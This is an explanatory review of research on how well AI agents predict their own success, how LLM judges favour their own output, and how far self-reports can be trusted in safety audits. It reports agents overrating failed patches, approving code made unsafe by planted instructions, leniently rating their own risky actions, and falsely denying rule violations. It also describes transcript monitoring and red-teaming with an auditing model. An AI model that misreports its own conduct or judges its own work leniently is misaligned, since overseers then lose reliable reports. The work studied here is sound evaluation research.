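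A model that states its overall success rate every time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, would not reveal the low AUROC. ECE sorts the estimates into bands and averages the gaps between the mean estimate and the success rate in each band, weighted by the number of estimates in the band. The constant answer gets an ECE of 0, the best possible score.

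The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the estimate and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. If a share r of tasks succeed, answering r every time scores

r × (1 − r)

which is 0.2275 for r = 0.35. Estimates that score worse than this are less accurate than the success rate alone.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) report a case close to the constant answer in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*. They recalibrated the probabilities that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B assigned to its own output while solving Python tasks. The resulting ECE of 0.002 looks almost perfect, but the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. The Brier score was 0.230, and always answering 35.6%, the success rate, would have scored 0.229. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses ECE only as a secondary measure to keep such predictors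 from looking strong.

### What coding agents predicted

Kaddour and colleagues sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Three frontier models of the time attempted the tasks. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. This agent could read the code but not run it.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
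|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The ordinary review after the task gave 72% of the failed patches a probability of at least 70%. A firm that merged everything above that line would have merged most of the failures. The Brier scores after the task were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, while stating each model's actual success rate every time would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. (The firm would need to know that rate, of course, and could learn it only from tasks with known outcomes.)

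All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the task than after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On a task about a web browser's dark-mode setting, the agent gave itself a 45% chance beforehand because it was unsure of the exact setting names. It raised this to 82% after seeing a neat patch, but the patch failed. However, the confidence intervals overlap heavily. For GPT-5.2-Codex they run from 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so the order could easily reverse on another 100 tasks. The more important result is that seeing the finished patch did not clearly improve the estimates.

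Estimates made during the run were no better. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Confidence fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the decline doesn't indicate growing awareness of trouble. Claude's fell slightly more on successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on failures. An operator who stopped the runs with the steepest drops would have stopped successful runs slightly more often than failed ones.

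Asking several models does not help much if they share the same bias. Before the task, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, with 50% as the cutoff between success and failure, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. They agreed so often because nearly every estimate was high. Three matching predictions would be strong evidence if the models made their mistakes independently, but they did not do so here.

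### Why asking for bugs improved calibration

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for flaws, edge cases and gaps before estimating the chance of success. In one case, a patch added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The agent told to look for bugs found that a later function would drop the field again and gave it 25%, and the patch failed. Across the 100 tasks, looking for bugs first reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

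Searching for faults could improve calibration in two ways. It might uncover real faults, which would lower the estimates for bad patches more than for good ones. Or it might make all the estimates more pessimistic, which also improves calibration when most patches fail. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so they simply became more pessimistic overall. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Those two models may have found real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant.

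A uniform shift doesn't require a more expensive review. Platt scaling, a standard method of recalibration, fits a curve to past estimates s and their outcomes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

The constants a and b stretch and shift the estimates to match the success rates as closely as possible. Applied to GPT's ordinary estimates, this lowered ECE to 0.01, far below the 0.30 from the search for bugs. Kaddour and colleagues describe no separate tasks for testing the curve, and a curve scored on the tasks used to fit it will look better than it is. The fit also cannot improve discrimination. As long as a is positive, the estimates stay in the same order and the AUROC stays at 0.58. The firm gets well-calibrated estimates bunched around 35%, which give it little information about any single patch.

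Better discrimination can come with worse calibration. Taking the higher of GPT's estimates from before and after the task gave that model's best discrimination in the study (AUROC 0.68) but also the worst calibration (ECE 0.44). The models may be overconfident partly because they favour their own patches, but they also overrated patches by others.

### Whether experience helps

Barkan and colleagues asked whether models predict their own success better when they are newer, have seen their own failures, or are further into a task. Their first experiment tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. More capable models made better predictions only within the Claude family.

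In the next experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row. Each job was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the tasks were chosen so that the model could solve about half. Accepting every job would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn $0.50 per offer. The model saw the outcome of each accepted job before the next offer. The experiment included 512 such sequences.

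GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every offer and roughly broke even. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time and began to make a profit, although its AUROC did not improve. It could already rank the tasks, but a model that accepts every offer doesn't use its ranking. All the models made close to rational decisions given their own estimates, so the losses came from the estimates. Calibration therefore matters to someone who acts on a fixed threshold, even when the order of the estimates stays the same.

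The last experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ten models. The working agent estimated its chance of success after each tool call and again after submitting its answer. Only four models discriminated significantly better after submitting than at the first step, and models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their estimates rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC, and then rose slowly on the rest as well.

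Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with Claude's confidence falling during the run. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts. Kaddour's prompt asked a separate agent to look for signs of confusion in the unfinished work, while Barkan's was put to the agent doing the work. It would be unwise to call either trend a property of Claude until someone has tried both prompts on the same runs.

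### Where the estimates are more informative

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues reported the most favourable early result, that models could predict which factual questions they would answer correctly. Kaddour and colleagues built on their measure for agents, but an agent's success depends on many steps, so it can be nearly sure of each one and still fail often. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 50 necessary steps right, it completes the task only about 60% of the time.

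A model's final estimate can still be useful after a long task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters search the web for answers to hard questions, and asked for a confidence score at every step. The score at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, much higher than anything Kaddour and colleagues measured. No signal that Li, Yu and colleagues tested averaged above 0.60 halfway through the task.

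Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one change, so an early score often rated a search the agent later abandoned. By the last step, confidence had risen by an average of 15 points in successful runs and fallen by 6 in the others. Restarting runs that had finished with low confidence also worked better than intervening partway through.

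One likely reason for the contrast with coding is that a search agent can compare its answer with every clue in the question, while a coding agent has to guess what the hidden tests will check. Some of the difference may also come from variation in how hard the questions are. Li and colleagues pooled eight runs per question, and a model can get a good AUROC over such a pool by recognising hard questions, even if it can't tell good runs from bad ones on the same question.

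### Newer models and terminal tasks

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success at command-line tasks from the description alone. They compared the predictions with success rates over 32 attempts per task, which are much less noisy than the result of a single run.

| Model | Overconfidence on OpenThoughts-TBLite (100 tasks) | Overconfidence on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder tasks) |
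|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. GLM-5.2 was clearly better calibrated, but this doesn't establish that it could identify the tasks it would fail. Its Brier score on the easier set was 0.21 (lower is better). Always predicting 73%, its actual success rate on that set, would have scored 0.20 against the outcomes of single attempts.

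A much newer frontier model's estimates were further off on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Removing problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found 9. The team formalised these in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, though a few proofs assume some geometric facts.

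The model's estimates were better at ranking the problems than at predicting how often it would succeed. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes a standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.52 to 0.91, and several of the solved problems shared a method. The way the problems were selected probably also exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because a model that searches a whole field for problems it expects to solve will tend to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated. The test is fair for a mathematician who asks a model what to work on next, but it is a poor guide to the model's calibration on tasks that someone else has chosen.

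### Training a model to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent for accurate confidence at every step. If the agent states c and the run ends with outcome y (1 or 0), the reward is

1 − (c − y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². This is highest when c = p, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

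The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, worked on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. Four versions of the training lowered its ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare, as its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Hathidara therefore also measured AUROC over the first three steps, both across different tasks and between successful and failed attempts at the same task. AUROC across tasks rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, though only one version's gain was statistically significant. AUROC within the same task stayed near 0.6, with no significant gain.

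The trained agent had thus become somewhat better at recognising hard tasks, but not at telling whether its current attempt was going well. Recognising hard tasks is enough to decide which ones a person should take over. Choosing the best of ten attempts at one task requires judging the individual attempts, and an AUROC pooled over many tasks can be high even if the agent cannot do this. The comparison within tasks was imprecise because at most 20 tasks had both successes and failures. In TextWorld, another text game, the agent's ability to judge its current attempt did improve early in the run, so this limitation may not hold generally.

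### Ranking outputs for review

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence can help with ranking but needs recalibration before anyone reads it as a probability. How much the ranking helps depends on the AUROC. At 0.85, sending the lowest-rated answers to a reviewer first would catch errors much faster than checking at random, but at 0.55, the AUROC of Claude's ordinary review in Kaddour's study, it would be little better than random.

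If a model's stated confidence ranks its solutions poorly, other signals may rank them better. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) asked a commercial model how sure it was of 139 solutions to hard programming problems, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.60. They also asked a second model whether each solution was correct, and its probability of answering "yes" reached an AUROC of 0.83. The team did not name the commercial model, so readers cannot check whether the result holds for its successors. Mammen and colleagues trained a classifier on agents' internal activations and got AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, but this method requires access to the model's weights.

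### Recalibrating on tasks with known outcomes

To recalibrate a model's estimates, an evaluator collects them on tasks with known outcomes, fits a curve such as Platt's, and tests it on held-out tasks. If the original estimates poorly distinguish successes from failures, the corrected ones will reveal little about which tasks the model solved. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, recalibrated scores from four small code models and found that the resulting probabilities matched outcomes much better but predicted little beyond the overall pass rate. Those scores came from token probabilities rather than from asking the models, but the same problem would arise with GPT's estimates in Kaddour's study.

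A correction can also fail when the tasks get harder. Suppose a model states a 90% chance of success on 80% of the tasks it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.33. If it succeeds on 60% of tasks overall, its actual chance of success when it states 90% is 67%, and a curve fitted to these tasks will convert 90% to 67%. If the model answers the same way on harder tasks, where it succeeds 20% of the time, its actual chance of success when it states 90% is 25%, but the curve will still convert 90% to 67%.

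Models usually lower their estimates on harder tasks, so subtracting the overconfidence measured on easier tasks can still work. Subtracting Tmax-9B's 22 points of overconfidence on the easier terminal tasks would have left its average estimate only about 2 points too high on the harder ones. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, so a correction fitted to tasks of medium difficulty would be wrong for both. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) tested a method that lets a model answer only when it seems reliable enough. When the method was tuned on an easier dataset, two small models had error rates several times the target.

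Each new model needs its own correction. Subtracting Claude Opus 4.5's 34-point correction from Gemini 3 Pro's estimates would have left Gemini with a predicted success rate of 43%, when the actual rate was 22%. Changing the prompt can also make a correction inaccurate, since just asking GPT to look for bugs moved its average estimate by 12 points.

The obvious remedy is to collect outcomes from the new tasks, and a small number may be enough. In *Pause and Reflect*, 25 labelled questions from the harder dataset brought errors back under control but reduced the number of answers. An evaluator who wants accurate probabilities will need more than that because, for example, 8 successes in 25 tasks are compatible with a true success rate from about 17% to 52%.

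## Testing whether a model judges its own work more leniently

Kaddour and colleagues found that models overrated both their own patches and other models' patches, so favouritism can explain only part of a model's confidence in its work. To measure that part, an evaluator has to separate three causes of a lenient verdict.

A model may choose its own output over a better one from another model, which is called self-preference. Evaluators test for this with a blind comparison in which they already know which answer is right. They show the model both answers without names, in both orders.

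A model may also rate the same output higher because the conversation presents it as the model's own work. This is called self-attribution bias. To measure it, the evaluator changes only where the output appears, putting it in a user's message in one test and in the model's own earlier reply in the other, and compares the ratings.

A model may also miss an error because of a blind spot it shares with the author, rather than leniency, and would then miss the same error in anyone's work. Reviewers from other model families can expose a shared blind spot by catching errors that the author's family misses.

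### The first evidence of self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, with neither labelled by source. The team showed every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" had no answer key for the quality of a summary, so it checked whether the models agreed. If GPT-4 is 60% confident that its own summary beats GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 judges quality in the same way, GPT-3.5 should be 40% confident in its own, for a total of 100%. The total was higher for every pair of models, which means each model rated its own summaries more favourably than the other model did. However, two models with different tastes would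 produce the same result if each wrote to its own taste. The models' choices also depended heavily on the order of the summaries. When the order changed, Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58% and GPT-4 in 25%.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. The team also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary wrongly labelled as theirs, but the swap made no clear difference on the other.

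### When the model's answer really is better

A strong model that prefers its own answer may be right to do so. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Surface* that the usual measures mix bias with quality, and they use reference judgements as a proxy for quality where no answer key exists. Tasks with checkable answers make it easier to separate bias from quality.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked at maths problems, factual questions and Python exercises where a model chose between its own answer and another, and exactly one was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer in these cases, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

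Both figures can be true because the model was rarely the one in error. Suppose Qwen has the right answer in 96 of 100 such cases and always chooses it. If it also chooses its own wrong answer in about three of the other four, 96 of its 99 votes for itself are justified. That may be good enough for ranking models, but only the four cases where Qwen was wrong show whether it can catch its own mistakes, and it misses about three of them.

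Even the 86% does not establish favouritism, because a model that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. For questions the judge had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and had the judge compare that with the same competing answer as before. They count as self-preference only the extra support the judge gives its own wrong answer compared with the other model's wrong answer.

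The control removed most of the effect. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The team also repeated the news summary test. On one collection, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average of 49% of its vote and other models' inferior summaries about 67%. This reversal is uncertain because GPT-5 had labelled which summaries were inferior and there were only 59 of them, but the repeat does not support the original finding.

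Some larger models still showed a real bias toward their own answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave 62% of its vote to its own wrong answers and about 43% to other models' wrong answers. The Qwen result comes from 50 questions, but Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar gap.

More recent models show little sign of self-preference when there is no prose for them to recognise. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rate the selections blind on a scale from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 4.88 on average and other models' selections 3.79, but nearly all the other judges also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average advantage of a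 judge's own selections was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. Including those two raised it to 0.18, but the effect across all ten judges was not significant in a statistical model that let the bias vary between judges.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass each of 5,685 tests, then compared the verdicts with the true results. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing programs about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains after controlling for difficulty and the quality of the judge, but the ratio is hard to attribute to favouritism alone. The errors left in GPT-5's programs are those it missed while writing them, whereas a weaker model's errors may be easy for it to detect.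 GPT-5 could therefore miss the same errors again when judging, which could account for much of the 20-fold difference.

### The same patch in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* showed that models correct an error more often in a user's message than in their own text. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to coding agents' reviews of their own work. They had the model rate the same output in different places, so that differences in quality between answers would not affect the comparison.

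Researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three formats. In the baseline, the user includes the output in a message that starts a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the previous-turn format, the output appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the output and rates it in a single reply.

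For code correctness, the models wrote patches for real software issues from SWE-bench that an older Llama model had failed to fix. They rated each patch out of 10, and a patch counted as working if it passed the project's tests.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Follow-up question | 0.92 |
| Same reply | 0.89 |

Most of the drop in AUROC came from the failing patches, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. The bias raised their ratings more than those of the working patches.

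The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied did little better than chance when they reviewed finished patches, though the tasks were harder and the prompts were different. The drop between formats is better evidence than the baseline itself, because the patches stayed the same across formats.

Khullar and colleagues also tested how models rate risk. They planted instructions to write something unsafe in code comments disguised as notes from the maintainers, and kept the patches in which the model had followed the instructions. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format presented the patch as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the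 opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

Judges may give milder ratings when asked in a follow-up question, whoever wrote the patch. To test this, the team put other models' patches into the judge's earlier turn, as if the judge had written them. The bias was strongest when the judge had actually written the patch and often vanished when it hadn't. The models therefore seem to respond to something in their own text, but the experiments do not identify what.

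Stating who wrote the patch had little effect. In a new conversation, prompts that credited the patch to the judge, to another model or to nobody usually produced average ratings within half a point of each other. In Chae and colleagues' study, by contrast, all ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "your own selection" than to selections labelled as another model's, but the average difference was only about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. That is about 7% of the scale's width, compared with usually no more than 5% in the code experiment, so the two results are fairly close. Labels probably influence judgments of taste in stories more than judgments of a patch's security.

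Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code and found no consistent change in the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues, using the control for hard questions, found inconsistent effects, including increases for some Qwen models.

All of these tasks were short, so the study did not test agents that review their work after hundreds of steps. Such an agent might be more lenient because its context contains more of its own text, or less lenient if a summary has replaced most of that text.

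### Why fixed examples flatter a reviewer

Suppose a team plans to ask its coding agent, in a follow-up question, to review each patch it writes. Testing this on new patches from the agent takes time, so the team collects patches that another model wrote earlier, pastes them into the conversation as the agent's own replies, and asks the agent to rate them. The test may not show any bias the agent has toward its own work, because the agent didn't write these patches.

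In the code correctness experiment, a judge rating another model's patches scored 0.99 in both the follow-up and the same-reply formats. A judge rating its own fresh patches scored 0.92 and 0.89, respectively. Khullar and colleagues attribute both results to Claude Sonnet 4 in their text, but according to the plot's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Sonnet 4 rated the same patches. If the caption is right, part of the gap could come from a difference between the two judges. That difference would not affect the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 on a model's own patches.

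The team's approval threshold would also be wrong. Suppose the team approves every patch rated 7 or higher, and in the test 2 of 100 failing patches score that high and another 12 score 5 or 6. If the agent rates its own failing patches two points higher, the team would approve all 14.

Apart from recognition, fixed examples can also make a reviewer look more accurate than it is because they contain another author's mistakes, which may be easier for the reviewer to see, as the results of *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* suggested. The test set should therefore consist of outputs the agent has just produced on tasks with known outcomes, rated in the exact format the team plans to use.

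### Strict with everyone, milder with itself

Testing whether a model is lenient towards its own work means comparing how it judges that work with how it judges the work of others, so the result is weak evidence of how strict the model is compared with other reviewers. For example, in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as auditors to look for solutions to hard science problems that reach the right answer by guessing or searching instead of by the derivation that the problem is meant to test.

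GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of those by other models, which looks like mild leniency. Yet the other two auditors flagged only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions. Anyone who replaced GPT-5.2's audit of itself with an outside audit would have found fewer problems. On a shared sample of 300 solutions, GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%, Gemini 26.4% and Claude 25.8%. (The 46.4% must come from a different sample or prompt than the self-audit figures, since an overall rate would have to lie between 35.3% and 41.9%.)

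The gap of 6.6 points is weak evidence of leniency, because GPT-5.2's solutions may have contained fewer shortcuts. The evidence on this is mixed. The other two auditors flagged about 26% of the shared sample but only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, which suggests that its work was cleaner than average. But the final panel found shortcuts in 35.7% of GPT-5.2's solutions, compared with 20.9% of Claude's and 14.1% of Gemini's. To settle this, an evaluator would need every auditor's flag rate on the same two sets of solutions. If the other auditors flag both sets equally often and GPT-5.2 flags its own less often, the difference is leniency.

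Ren and colleagues did not let models judge their own solutions in the final panel, although excluding those votes lowered the panel's agreement with human experts from 77.7% of solutions to 75.4%. Adding a weaker model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the third vote lowered agreement to 72.7%. They accepted the lower agreement because the study compares models with one another, and a model that voted on its own score would have a conflict of interest.

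The rule itself distorts comparisons by making it harder to flag solutions by panel members. For most models, two of three votes are enough to flag a solution, but when a panel member wrote it, both remaining auditors must agree. If each auditor independently caught 60% of the shortcuts, the panel would catch 65% of those by outside models but only 36% of those by its own members. The team therefore used a single judge from outside the model family when comparing successive versions within that family.

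### Fresh contexts, other families and panels

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to have the model review the work in a new conversation. The evaluator copies in the task, the patch and any record the reviewer needs, then asks for a rating. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, because the provider can reuse much of the earlier computation when a conversation continues. It doesn't remove blind spots shared by the author and reviewer, since the same model still reads the task in the same way.

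A reviewer from another family has a better chance of catching those errors. A smaller model from the same developer is a poor substitute, because Pombal and colleagues found that judges also favour other models in their family. Family names are an imperfect guide to which models are related, because many developers train their models on text from other companies' models. Changing the reviewer also changes the standard. A firm that moved its audits from Claude to GPT-5.2 might see the share of flagged solutions rise from 26% to 46% without any change in the work. A stricter reviewer is not necessarily more accurate. Under the strictest version of the audit instructions, GPT-5.2 flagged 73% of the solutions and agreed with the experts only slightly more than expected by chance.

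A panel of judges can reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges, each from a different model family, on a test of following precise instructions. Self-preference fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. Including good judges helped more than including varied ones. Consistent with this, agreement with the experts fell when Ren and colleagues replaced Claude on their panel with a weaker model.

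Voting cannot remove errors that all the reviewers share. Suppose that each of three reviewers misses 20 of 100 faults. If their misses are independent, the majority misses about 10. If 15 of the 20 are the same faults for all three, the majority misses about 16, and adding reviewers who also miss those 15 will not bring the number below 15.

Ren and colleagues' panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The team concluded that the remaining errors were not random, so voting would not average them out. Many could be caught only by redoing the work. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The team's first auditor accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1,867.

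An evaluator can measure how often reviewers miss the same faults by giving them outputs with known faults. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of the faults should have about 4% in common. If they miss the same 15%, the second reviewer adds little, and the money would be better spent on a calculator, a test suite or a human expert. The faults should also vary in difficulty, because reviewers that all catch the easy ones and miss the hard ones will miss many of the same faults even if they share no training.

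## Self-reports in safety audits and in developers' own measurements

A reviewer can find out whether a patch works by examining or testing it. An auditor often has to find out whether an agent read the answer file, exceeded its permissions, or did badly on purpose. The finished work may contain no trace of such conduct, so asking the agent is tempting.

A model's self-report can be false because the model lacks the relevant information. An agent that copied a solution from a cached file may have had no sign that the file was off limits. In a long run, a summary may have replaced the record of the steps in question, so the model answers without seeing them. Training can also reward false reports. If graders score runs higher when they end with "I followed all instructions", training will make that sentence more likely whether or not it is true.

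Showing a model the full record of its run may correct errors in its self-report that come from missing information, but it does little against a trained habit of giving favourable answers. Models' overconfidence about their success and leniency towards their own actions also bias their self-reports in their favour.

### Admissions and denials

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, and a complete log shows that it broke a rule in 50 of them. After each run, an auditor asks the agent whether it broke any rules.

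| | Broke a rule | Followed the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model admits a violation | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Model denies a violation | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

An admission raises the probability of a violation from 5% to 75%, because 30 of the 40 admissions are true. A denial lowers it from 5% to about 2%. The agent admits a violation in 60% of the runs that contain one and in 1.05% of clean runs, so the likelihood ratio of an admission is 57. The ratio of a denial, as evidence that the agent followed the rules, is only about 2.5. An auditor who trusted every denial would miss 20 of the 50 violations.

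Admissions are stronger evidence here because false ones are rare. That is a reasonable guess for most models, since training mostly rewards work that looks finished and compliant and seldom rewards claims of misconduct. But a model can make a false admission because a question such as "how did you get around the tests?" presupposes guilt, or because it reads a rule too broadly and reports a permitted web search as cheating. The social pressure that made models abandon right answers in Chang and Geng's experiments might also make them admit to things they did not do. If the model in the example falsely admitted a violation in 95 of the 950 clean runs, only 30 of its 125 admissions (24%) would be true.

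An auditor can check a model's admission by asking for details that a log can confirm, such as which file the model opened and at what step. If the log shows the model opening the answer file, the admission served only as a lead, and the finding doesn't depend on the model's honesty. Treating an unchecked admission as proof is much riskier, because the auditor needs to know how often the model falsely admits to this kind of violation.

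A denial gives the auditor far fewer specifics to look up. To confirm "I did not read the answer file", someone has to search the whole log, and after that search the denial provides no further evidence.

The admission rates may also mislead, because the methods used to find the known violations probably catch crude ones most easily. A model that admits 60% of the known violations may admit far fewer of the subtle ones, for which an auditor would most want to rely on self-reports.

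### Why auditors ask at all

People can read only a tiny part of what agents do at a large developer. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per 1,000, which means people see about one in every one to two million. Asking the agent a question at the end of each run takes little effort by comparison and can cover every run.

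A more ambitious argument is that a model might have access to facts about itself that an outsider lacks. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) studied questions about a model's behaviour whose answers an evaluator can check. For example, they ran a model several times on a prompt and on an edited version of it, and asked the model in a separate conversation whether the edit would change its answer.

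In one case, the edit added a short misleading statement to a maths problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Both had predicted their answers would not change. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that it would use certain built-in functions in a short Python program, but it used them in one of five programs.

These examples were chosen to show failures. To measure overall results, Zeng and colleagues compare each model with a simple predictor that uses only how often the model behaves in a certain way. By this measure, the models' self-reports were somewhat informative about their own behaviour, but scored far below the maximum.

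The team also checked whether that knowledge is private, in which case Llama should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. But after training on such questions, the stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. The evidence is mixed, because in another pairing, Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, a model did have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Still, an auditor may get better predictions of a small model's behaviour from a more capable model than from the small model itself.

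An agent reporting on a run it has just finished has that run in its context. But most of the information it can draw on is also in the transcript, which a second model can read.

### Using self-reports to guide an automated auditor

The same study tested whether self-reports help an auditor find unsafe behaviour. It used Petri, a framework in which an auditing model talks to a target model, simulates the target's tools and tries to bring out misconduct. Before each of 100 scenarios, the target answered three questions: what it was uncertain about, what it might miss, and what combination of pressure and context would most likely lead it to do something wrong. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the answers and planned up to ten turns of conversation. The target kept no memory of the questions.

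Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the target's conduct without seeing the self-report. Afterwards, it read the report and judged whether at least one predicted failure had occurred. It found at least one in 56% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 53% for GPT-OSS-20B and 52% for Qwen3-8B, each with a margin of about 10 points.

A rate of about half is hard to interpret without a comparison. The reports often listed many possible failures, so a single match was fairly easy to get, and a generic list written by another model might have matched as often. The predictions could also have helped cause the failures, because the auditor designed attacks around the reports in 69% to 89% of scenarios and so looked hardest where the target had said it was weak. A fairer test would use an auditor that had not read the predictions.

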